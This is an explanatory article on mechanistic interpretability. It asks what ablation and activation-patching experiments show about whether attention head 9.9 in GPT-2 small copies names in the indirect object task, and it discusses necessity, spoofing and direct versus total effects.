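# Causal evidence for claims that a neural network component performs a function

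## Neural network components and the ways of intervening on them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how the operations of a trained neural network's parts produce its outputs. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical parameters until the outputs are good, but it doesn't provide a description of the resulting computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of recovering that computation into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

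Researchers typically describe a component's function in a short sentence, such as "this attention head copies names". They usually test the description with an intervention, in which they alter the component while the network runs, let everything else compute as before, and record the change in the output. Whether the result supports the description depends a good deal on how they alter the component and on what they count as a component.

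### A transformer's forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. One such calculation is called a forward pass.

The pass starts with a vector for each token, which encodes the token's identity and its position in the text. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. Each position keeps a running vector throughout the pass, called the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and add their results back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. This makes interventions easy to define, because a researcher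 can subtract or replace one part's contribution without changing the others already there.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each consists of 12 attention heads, which run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on one position at a time: it passes the stream vector through a wide row of neurons and adds the result. Only the heads carry information from one position to another. A head's output at position *i* takes three steps:

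$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

Here $x_j$ is the rescaled stream at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that stay fixed once training ends. $A_{ij}$ is the share of position *i*'s attention that goes to position *j*. Each share is between 0 and 1, and the shares from any one position add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from position *i* with a "key" vector from each position up to and including *i*.

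The shares $A_{ij}$ determine which positions a head attends to, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what it writes based on them. Attention shares are easy to plot but also easy to over-interpret, because a head can attend strongly to a word and still write a vector that doesn't depend on which word it was.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary token a score, called its logit. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the final stream is a sum, each head adds its own amount to every logit, if we ignore the rescaling, which depends on the whole stream. A head can also affect the logits indirectly, by changing the input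 to later heads and MLPs.

### What can count as a component

A component is any named part of a network that a researcher can intervene on. The obvious candidates are the parts defined by the architecture, but each has a drawback. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but each holds so much that learning that a layer matters explains little, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Single neurons are the smallest of these parts, but many respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron sensitive to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Attention heads are convenient to search, since GPT-2 small has only 144, but most also do more than one job. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components.

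Researchers therefore also construct components. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, and several directions together span a subspace. There are infinitely many directions and subspaces, so finding good ones takes an optimisation procedure. One widely used method is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature. The code for removing a feature is much like the code for removing a head, but the weights that define the feature come from a separate training run. That training introduces its own confounds, as Mueller and colleagues point out, and these also affect any claim about the feature.

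### The indirect object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, while John is the subject. The task is therefore called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

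Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The mean probability of the right name was 49%, because other words also receive some of the probability.

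Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over probability for two reasons. First, it is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as components that only detect that a name comes next. Second, a component's contribution changes it by roughly the same amount whatever the starting value, whereas adding 2 to a logit might raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

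The model is tiny by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use the task, partly because the published account gives them components they did not choose themselves. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it for this reason, to check a result first obtained on components that its authors had picked. Other papers use the task to study newer kinds of component. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines learned features in GPT-2 small. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examines low-dimensional subspaces in six models, and intervening on the chosen subspace reversed the answer in all six.

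### Ablation and activation patching

Every intervention discussed here has the same form. Run the model on an input *x* and note some score *m*. Run it again on the same input, with the component *z* forced to a different value, and take the difference:

$$\text{effect} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here, $z_1$ is the value the component takes without intervention, and *do* marks the value the researcher imposes. Nothing is random once the input and the intervention are fixed. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) states that chance therefore enters only through the sampling of prompts and interventions.

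In an ablation, $z_2$ is a value meant to carry no information about the task. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average output. They instead used the mean output over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", computed separately for each template. A head's output then still carries the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. The choice of value therefore affects what a drop in the score means.

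An activation carries many facts at once, and ablation can disturb all of them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", where the model's activations reflect that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence concerns a location. An ablation that hurts performance may have disturbed any of these. Activation patching is more selective because it takes the replacement value from a run on a second prompt, which the researcher chooses to differ from the first in only one respect.

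For the indirect object task, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, make the second prompt by changing the repeated name. The clean prompt is the one above. The corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is John. The procedure then needs three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Store the component's activation and record the logit difference, Mary minus John.
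2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same difference, still Mary minus John.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the component's activation with the stored one, let everything downstream recompute, and record the difference once more.

The transfer can also go the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions answer different questions.

To compare components, researchers express the result as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

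$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched score} - \text{corrupted score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{corrupted score}}$$

In an invented example, the clean run scores 3.6, the corrupted run −3.4 and the patched run −1.65. The patch raises the score by 1.75, and the clean and corrupted scores differ by 7.0, so the recovery is 1.75/7.0, or 0.25. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the score, and 1 means it fully restored the clean score. Recovery can also fall outside this range. Patching in a head that works against the right answer would push the score below that of the corrupted run, and a patched score of −4.1 gives a recovery of −0.1.

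Recovery can give a false positive. In the same example, if a patch destroyed the model's ability to tell the two names apart and made both logits equal, the patched score would be 0. The recovery would then be 3.4 / 7.0, or 0.49, though the patch would have restored no information about Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this error, which arises because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer, so general damage raises the recovery. They recommend also looking at the two logits separately.

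Interventions can vary in strength. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) moves activations gradually from their clean to their corrupted values and plots the change in the logit as a fraction of the full change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* varies the dose from a quarter of a full swap to four times a full swap.

### The circuit and the claim about head 9.9

Wang and colleagues used these tools to assemble a circuit, a set of components that they claim work together to perform the task. It contains 26 heads in seven classes. The label 9.9 means layer 9, head 9, counting both from zero.

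| Class | Heads | Role in the account of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
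| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but write against them |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the name movers' work after an ablation of the name movers |

In the original account, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name mover heads, and so where those heads attend. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong answer, which misleadingly suggests that they lower John's logit directly. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues kept running throughout. Ablating all the MLPs after the first reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so performance on the task depends on more than the circuit's 26 heads.

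From here on, the example is one row of the table, the claim that head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name to the output. Wang and colleagues found this head with a refinement of patching called path patching. For each head, they ran an ordinary prompt, replaced the head's output with its value on the matching three-name prompt, and froze all the other heads at their original values, so that the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLPs. Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference. The refinement made a difference, because when Zhang and Nanda ran ordinary patching over all the heads, with the two-name corruption described above, only one of the three name movers stood out.

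Path patching shows that something in head 9.9's output matters for choosing Mary over John, but not how the head produces it. Wang and colleagues investigated this with three further measurements of the name movers. First, from the last token, these heads give the indirect object an average of 0.59 of their attention. Second, the more attention a head gives to a name, the more it writes in the direction that raises that name's logit (a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples). Third, they computed a "copy score" by taking the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplying it by the head's $W_O W_V$ and then by the unembedding matrix, and checking how often the same name was among the top five tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

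This is good evidence by the field's standards, and the copy score is hard to explain if the heads do nothing like copying. But the attention figure and the correlation don't come from interventions, and the copy score is calculated from the head's weights. That calculation assumes that the head attends perfectly to the name and reads the stream as it stood after layer 0, whereas in a real forward pass 9.9 reads a stream to which eight more layers have added. Head 9.9 also doesn't determine the answer alone. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, transplanted the outputs of heads between prompts and found that no single head or pair of heads in GPT-2 small was enough to transfer the answer.

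Elhage and colleagues also tried to define a copying head, in much smaller models, but could not settle on a definition. Their working test is whether the matrix that maps an attended token to its effect on the logits has mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly means that groups of tokens raise their own scores. By that test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy. But a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some attended tokens' own scores. In somewhat larger models, the researchers also saw heads that pass on a word's gender, number or tense but not the word itself, so whether those heads copy depends on the definition.

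The claim that head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name is therefore stronger than the claim that it has a large effect on the logits. To copy the name, the head would have to read which name appears at the position it attends to, do this for names in general, and write the name in a form that the model's answer depends on. Which experiments would show that it does all three?

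## What a functional claim says

A testable functional claim has five parts: the component, the operation it performs, the inputs on which it does so, the behaviour the operation contributes to, and the rival operation the component would be performing if the claim were false. The claim "head 9.9 copies the indirect object's name" includes only the first two. Without the other three, it is unclear which result would count against it.

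### Filling the slots for head 9.9

"Head 9.9" is ambiguous, because a head writes a vector at every position in the text. Wang and colleagues treat each head at each token position as a separate unit, and their evidence about the name movers comes from the last token. The component is therefore head 9.9's output at the last token, and the experiment's code has to target that output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that an intervention attached at the wrong point in the code can ablate the wrong quantity.

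The operation has to be a rule that links what the head reads to what it writes. For copying, a usable rule is that the more the head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues hypothesized more broadly that these heads copy whatever they attend to, which would include words like "store". But they computed the copy score only for names, so the score supports the narrower rule.

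The inputs are sentences made by filling the 15 templates from a list of 100 English first names, each a single token long. The claim does not cover surnames or names that span two tokens.

The behaviour is the model's preference for the indirect object over the subject, measured by the logit difference. Under this measure, a head that raised every name's logit equally would not count as a contributor. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the search for a mechanism typically begins by characterising the phenomenon, and that a model's success at an input-output task doesn't reveal how it succeeds.

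There are at least two rival explanations of what head 9.9 does. It might add the same amount to every name's logit, or it might only pass on the answer "Mary" after an earlier part of the network has computed it. Unless a rival explanation is named, almost any effect of the head can seem to confirm the original claim.

The completed claim is that, on sentences from these templates, head 9.9 reads the name it attends to and raises that name's logit at the last token, which helps the model predict the indirect object. The claim doesn't imply that head 9.9 selects Mary. In Wang and colleagues' account, that happens earlier, when the S-inhibition heads steer head 9.9's attention.

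### Causal relevance and causal role

Suppose a researcher ablates head 9.9 and the logit difference falls. This shows that the head is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour. It doesn't establish the head's causal role, which is the particular operation by which it contributes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does.

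When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The first result alone suggests that the region is necessary for song, but the second suggests that it isn't. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream. A similar problem arises in language models because later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, so the measured effect depends on their response as well as on the head.

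Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation first and then derive its consequences: where and when an effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change and how, and which should stay about the same. The last of these is easy to neglect, but it often distinguishes between rival claims about what the component does. For example, if head 9.9 copies names, removing Mary's name from its input should barely change its effect on John's logit. The advice doesn't specify how much change counts as "about the same", so the researcher has to set that threshold before running the experiment.

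The distinction between relevance and role is one of five principles in their paper, which rest on a preliminary one, numbered zero:

- P0: Every inference depends on the measurement. Activation patching, for instance, gives different results with different corruptions and metrics.
- P1: The choice of component is itself a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters can decode task variables from the whole population of neurons even after excluding the individually selective ones.
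- P2: Information can be present without being in use. Many parts of the human visual system carry information about an object's category, but only some of these representations predict how people categorise it.
- P3: Causal relevance is not causal role.
- P4: Knowing each part's role leaves open how the roles depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced a motor planning area in one hemisphere of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres it had not recovered by the end of the delay, which suggests that each side can restore the other.
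- P5: Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider their choice of component.

The claim about head 9.9 falls under P3, whereas the claim that 26 heads form a circuit also falls under P4.

Evidence that an attention head is causally relevant to an operation may not establish the head's role in it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies four tests to heads that seem to carry an operation. The first ablates the head and checks for selective damage to one family of prompts. The second checks whether a linear classifier can read the operation from the head's activation. The third restores the clean activation after the ablation. The fourth moves the activation from a prompt that requires operation A into a matched prompt that requires operation B. If the head carries the operation in a portable form, this should shift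 the model towards A's answer more than control patches that preserve the computation, preserve the answer or match the size of the disturbance. As the title indicates, a head can pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Such a head is causally relevant, but the claim that it holds a portable state for the operation is unsupported.

Even a successful transfer may not show what role a component plays. *Causal Evidence*, an undated page from a framework for validating mechanistic claims, gives the example of a claim that a head "performs name mover behavior". The evidence is that patching the name signal through the head transfers the behaviour and that ablating the head destroys it. A head that only relayed an answer computed elsewhere would also pass both tests. The page acknowledges this problem with the example of a wire, which computes nothing even though cutting it stops the signal.

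### Function in philosophy

The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function in circulating blood is to pump, and the sound it makes contributes nothing to circulation. On this view a component has a function only relative to a behaviour, so a functional claim has to name the behaviour. For example, researchers first described induction heads as continuing repeated patterns: after the sequence A, B, … A, they help the model predict B. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a signal of where the first "John" appears. Both descriptions of induction heads can be correct, because they concern different behaviours.

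Later philosophers of science asked what makes something a working part of a mechanism. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, on which a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how researchers alter the parts of a posited mechanism one by one to learn what each contributes. Carl Craver's criterion of mutual manipulability adds a reverse test, in which engaging the system in the behaviour should also change the part. For head 9.9, this means changing which name is repeated and checking that the head's attention and output change too. A computer's power supply fails this test because, although cutting the power stops the model from answering, the supply works the same way whichever name the model gives.

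James Woodward draws two further distinctions among causal relations. A relation is stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change, and specific if different values of the cause produce different values of the effect. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense, unlike its on/off switch. If head 9.9 copies names, it works like the dial, producing Mary when given Mary and Alice when given Alice. Ablation only turns the head off, so it can't show whether the output depends on which name the head receives. To test that, a researcher has to supply several different names and check that the output changes to match each one.

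### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply them to refusal, where a model declines to comply with a harmful request. Let *h* be the activations at some layer and *y* be whether the model refuses.

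- Association: do the activations predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? If so, an observer can decode refusal from this layer. Whether the layer computes it remains open.
- Intervention: does forcing the activations to some value $\tilde{h}$ change the refusal rate, so that $p(y \mid do(h = \tilde{h})) \neq p(y)$? If so, intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. The result doesn't make this layer *the* refusal mechanism, and it may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal).
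- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, which change to *h* would have made the model refuse? The answer concerns that forward pass only.

Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the kind of question from the quantity that would answer it, which they call the estimand. The estimand for a probe of refusal is how well the activations predict refusal, while the estimand for an intervention is how much it changes the refusal rate. A researcher can measure the first precisely without learning the second, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

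The same problem affects the correlation between a name mover's attention to a name and how much the head adds to that name's logit. The correlation could arise because the head copies the name it attends to. It could also arise because the head relays an answer, if an earlier computation had already selected Mary and its result both directed the head's attention to "Mary" and supplied the answer the head passed on.

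Interventional estimands need more detail than researchers often give. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* writes them as an average over inputs and interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(x,i) \sim D \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(x,i)\,]$$

Here *D* is the stated distribution of inputs, Π the stated distribution of interventions, and *Y* the score from running input *x* under intervention *i*. Changing either distribution changes the claim. In one of the paper's examples, the experimenter swaps each variable of a proposed explanation between two runs with probability *p*. Setting *p* to 0.1 tests the explanation under mild disturbance, and setting it to 0.5 makes the disturbance much more severe. For Wang and colleagues' path patching of head 9.9, *D* covers the prompts from their templates, each paired with a three-name prompt, and the intervention is always the same replacement.

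Even a precise estimate is usually consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. A new experiment can shrink this class only if the hypotheses in it predict different results. Repeating an old experiment on more prompts narrows the error bars on θ but doesn't shrink the class.

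### Can a rerun verify a counterfactual claim?

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This caution is well founded in most sciences. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of someone who wonders whether an aspirin would have relieved a headache. Nobody can go back and give the same person the aspirin to find out. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that Pearl's framework therefore requires a fully specified causal model to answer such questions.

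Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have written if its layer 5 activations had been those from "The Colosseum is in". The standard procedure for answering such a question has three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer from the actual run whatever unobserved factors shaped it. The second is to set layer 5 to its Colosseum value. The third is to compute the output with the inferred factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a structural model for the other two.

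A claim about what a model would have output if specific activations had been different seems easier to check than most counterfactual claims in science. The input and the edit together fix every value in a forward pass, so there are no unobserved factors to infer. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the edit, and the output is the counterfactual answer for that run. If the model samples its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random draws. Small numerical differences between runs can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied.

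But the answer can be correct and still be uninformative. Suppose the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the edit replaces all of layer 5 at every position. All later layers then compute exactly what they compute for the Colosseum, so the model must give its Colosseum answer, presumably "Rome". The same would be true at any other layer, so the result provides no information about what layer 5 does. Joshi and colleagues also reject the inference that the layer encodes location.

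Rerunning the model also can't determine which edit a verbal counterfactual refers to. "If head 9.9 had not copied Mary's name" could mean that the head's output is zero, an average, or one that carries another name, and these may have different effects. The counterfactual must also specify whether later heads keep their original outputs or respond to the change. Both versions are legitimate, but they have different answers. "The name that the head carries" is a description in human terms, and someone has to argue that a given vector corresponds to it. Joshi and colleagues are right that this step needs assumptions beyond the ability to intervene, and that one rerun doesn't establish anything about other prompts.

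### What three accounts of head 9.9 predict

Derived predictions are easier to compare if each account is a formula. Let $c_n$ be the amount that head 9.9 adds directly to the logit of name *n* at the last token, again ignoring the final rescaling. In simplified form, the accounts are:

$$\text{copies:}\quad c_n = k \sum_{j:\,t_j = n} A_j \qquad\quad \text{boosts:}\quad c_n = b \qquad\quad \text{relays:}\quad c_n = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } n = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

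The sum runs over the positions *j* where the token $t_j$ is the name *n*. Here $A_j$ is the attention the head gives to position *j*, and *a* is the answer that an earlier part of the network has computed. The constants *k*, *b* and *r* are positive.

In an invented example, head 9.9 gives 0.6 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.1 to each "John", and *k* is 5. Copying then adds 3 to Mary's logit and 1 to John's, a lead of 2 for Mary. Relaying produces the same lead if *r* is 2. Boosting produces no lead, whatever *b* is. The logit difference on an ordinary run therefore can't distinguish copying from relaying.

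The table lists each account's predictions for six interventions. "Lead" means Mary's logit minus John's. All rows except the last concern head 9.9's direct contribution.

| Intervention | Copies the name | Boosts any name | Relays an answer found earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 9.9's output with its output on the three-name prompt; freeze the other heads | Lead shrinks | Lead unchanged | Lead shrinks |
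| Set 9.9's direct contribution to zero; read each name's logit separately | Mary's logit falls most, John's a little, absent names' not at all | Every name's logit falls equally | Only Mary's logit falls |
| Give the S-inhibition heads their outputs from the prompt where Mary is the repeated name | 9.9 attends to "John" and raises John | 9.9 still favours neither name | 9.9 raises John, if these heads help to find the answer |
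| Fix 9.9's attention; replace the value vector it reads at "Mary" with the one from the same sentence about Alice | 9.9 raises Alice instead of Mary | 9.9 still favours neither name | 9.9 still raises Mary |
| Fix 9.9's attention; from the second "John" onwards, take its value vectors from the prompt where Mary is the repeated name | 9.9 still raises Mary | 9.9 still favours neither name | 9.9 raises John |
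| Ablate all three name movers; let later heads recompute | Depends on the later heads | Lead unchanged | Depends on the later heads |

The top row is Wang and colleagues' path patching experiment. They found a large drop, which rules out boosting as the whole explanation. Head 9.9 could still boost all names as well as copy one. The replacement value comes from prompts that also call for a name, so it would preserve any such boost. Setting the head's contribution to zero and reading each logit separately would reveal the boost.

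They also swapped the S-inhibition signals. The name movers' attention shifted to the first "John", and the model's logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16. This is strong evidence about how the model directs the name movers' attention, because they measured an intermediate quantity and it changed as predicted. It is weaker evidence for copying, since relaying would produce the same reversal. Also, −3.16 is the logit difference for the whole model, not for head 9.9 alone.

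The two rows with fixed attention separate copying from relaying because they change what the head reads. The wire objection applies to tests that only remove or transplant a component's output. Wang and colleagues did not study the name movers' value vectors further, because the copy score already suggested copying. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a different head, L11.H4, which works against the correct answer. When the experimenters shuffled the values among the attended positions but kept the attention fixed, this opposing effect shrank sharply. The head's output therefore depended on which content was at each position, not only on the attention pattern.

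GPT-2 small's architecture limits how head 9.9 could relay an answer. The vector at "Mary" depends only on the words up to that point, so it can't reflect the later repetition of "John". A finished answer could reach head 9.9 only from the second "John" or a later position. Since the name movers give most of their attention to the indirect object, "Mary", relaying would have to rely on their remaining attention. That makes relaying less plausible than copying, but doesn't rule it out.

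Ablation, in the bottom row, is the most familiar experiment but the least informative one here. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers and let the later heads respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%. On its own, this result favours the account that the heads boost every name equally, which the path patching result had already ruled out.

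## What removing a component shows about necessity

GPT-2 small keeps 95% of its logit difference on the indirect object task when its three name mover heads are removed, although experiments with path patching showed that each head contributes substantially to that difference. Whether one of these heads, 9.9, is necessary therefore depends on how a researcher defines "necessary".

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing its contribution damages or abolishes the behaviour. A researcher can measure this on one prompt or on average. Let $m(x)$ be the score on prompt *x* in an ordinary run, and let $\tilde{z}$ be the value that replaces the component's output *z*:

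$$n(x) = m(x) - m(x \mid do(z = \tilde{z})), \qquad N = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,n(x)\,]$$

Here $n(x)$ is the loss on one prompt and *N* is the average loss over a distribution of prompts *D*. *N* can be small even when the effects on individual prompts are large, because those effects can cancel out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and recorded the effect on each of 5,000 tokens. The effect of removing the same head varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without it.

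Neither quantity determines whether the model still gives the right answer. If an ablation lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5, Mary still has the higher logit, so the share of right answers is worth reporting too.

### What the replacement value removes and adds

Four ablations are in common use or have strong arguments behind them:

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | What it can add by accident |
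|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the component writes, including any constant part | A value far from the component's usual output |
| Mean | The average output over a reference set of prompts | Whatever varies across the reference set | A blend that may match no real prompt |
| Resample | The output on another prompt, drawn at random | Information about this prompt | Information about the other prompt |
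| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Information about this prompt | As little as any constant can |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from removing a component into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later parts of the network would have used. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in the replacement activation. It can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. The measured drop in performance includes both parts, but only deletion bears on whether the component is necessary.

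The choice can change the conclusion, as in this invented example. A model chooses between two names. One component outputs 6 when the first name is right and 4 when the second is right. Later layers subtract 5, its average output, and add the result to the first name's lead over the second. The rest of the network adds 0.5 in favour of whichever name is right. The right name therefore leads by 1.5 on an ordinary run.

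| Replacement | Right name's lead, first name right | Right name's lead, second name right | Average lead | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Zero | −4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Mean (5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Resample (4 or 6) | 1.5 or −0.5 | 1.5 or −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

All three ablations lower the average lead by the same amount. Mean ablation changes no answers, so a researcher who looks only at accuracy would conclude that the component does nothing. Zero ablation makes half the answers wrong, because an output of 0 pushes the model strongly towards the second name on every prompt. Resample ablation also makes half the answers wrong, all of them on prompts where the borrowed value points to the wrong name. In both cases the errors come from spoofing, since the other 0.5 would have been enough to get every answer right.

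Li and Janson's optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant allows. It replaces the component's output with

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid do(z = a)),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's ordinary output and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated output departs from it. The value $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular one. By definition, no other constant does less damage. A random replacement drawn without regard to the prompt does the average damage of the constants it is drawn from, so it can't do less either. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore be spoofing. There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

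Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared these rankings with a benchmark ranking based on replacements computed on a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These figures cover all components, many of which probably do little for the task, so we can't infer from them how much of head 9.9's measured effect is spoofing.

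Optimal ablation can also miss a component's contribution, because it measures only whether the model needs what the component conveys about the individual prompt. If head 9.9 added the same boost to every name on every prompt, the best constant would preserve that boost, and the head would appear to do nothing.

The same issue arises with mean ablation, which preserves whatever is constant across the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names because every ordinary prompt in the task repeats a name. Averaging over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs to solve the task.

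The ranking of ablation methods varies between models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads. Ablating half of these neurons in the language model Mistral 7B lowered next-token accuracy from 60% to 50% with mean values, 48% with zeros and between 18% and 27% with resampled values. They drew the resampled values from runs on random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than resampling from similar prompts. In an image model, zero and mean ablation did about equally well. Pochinkov and colleagues point out that most attention neurons have outputs centred near zero, which would explain why the two methods often agree. Zero is an unusual value for the minority whose outputs are centred elsewhere.

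The choice of ablation method also affects how many components seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the researchers had to keep more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation to maintain good performance.

### Total and direct effects

Even with an ideal replacement value, the rest of the network responds to the change. To separate the component's own contribution from this response, let *R* stand for all the later components and $R(x)$ for their values on the ordinary run. Then:

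$$\text{TE}(x) = m(x) - m(x \mid do(z = \tilde{z})), \qquad \text{DE}(x) = m(x) - m(x \mid do(z = \tilde{z},\, R = R(x)))$$

The total effect, TE, equals $n(x)$, with later components recomputing after the ablation. To measure the direct effect, DE, the researcher holds later components at their original values, so the ablation changes the logits only through what the component itself adds to the final stream. Both effects are positive here when the ablation lowers the score. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the opposite sign for both.

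Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes later in the network have made up for the other 0.3. They measure self-repair as this difference between the direct effect and the total effect (DE − TE).

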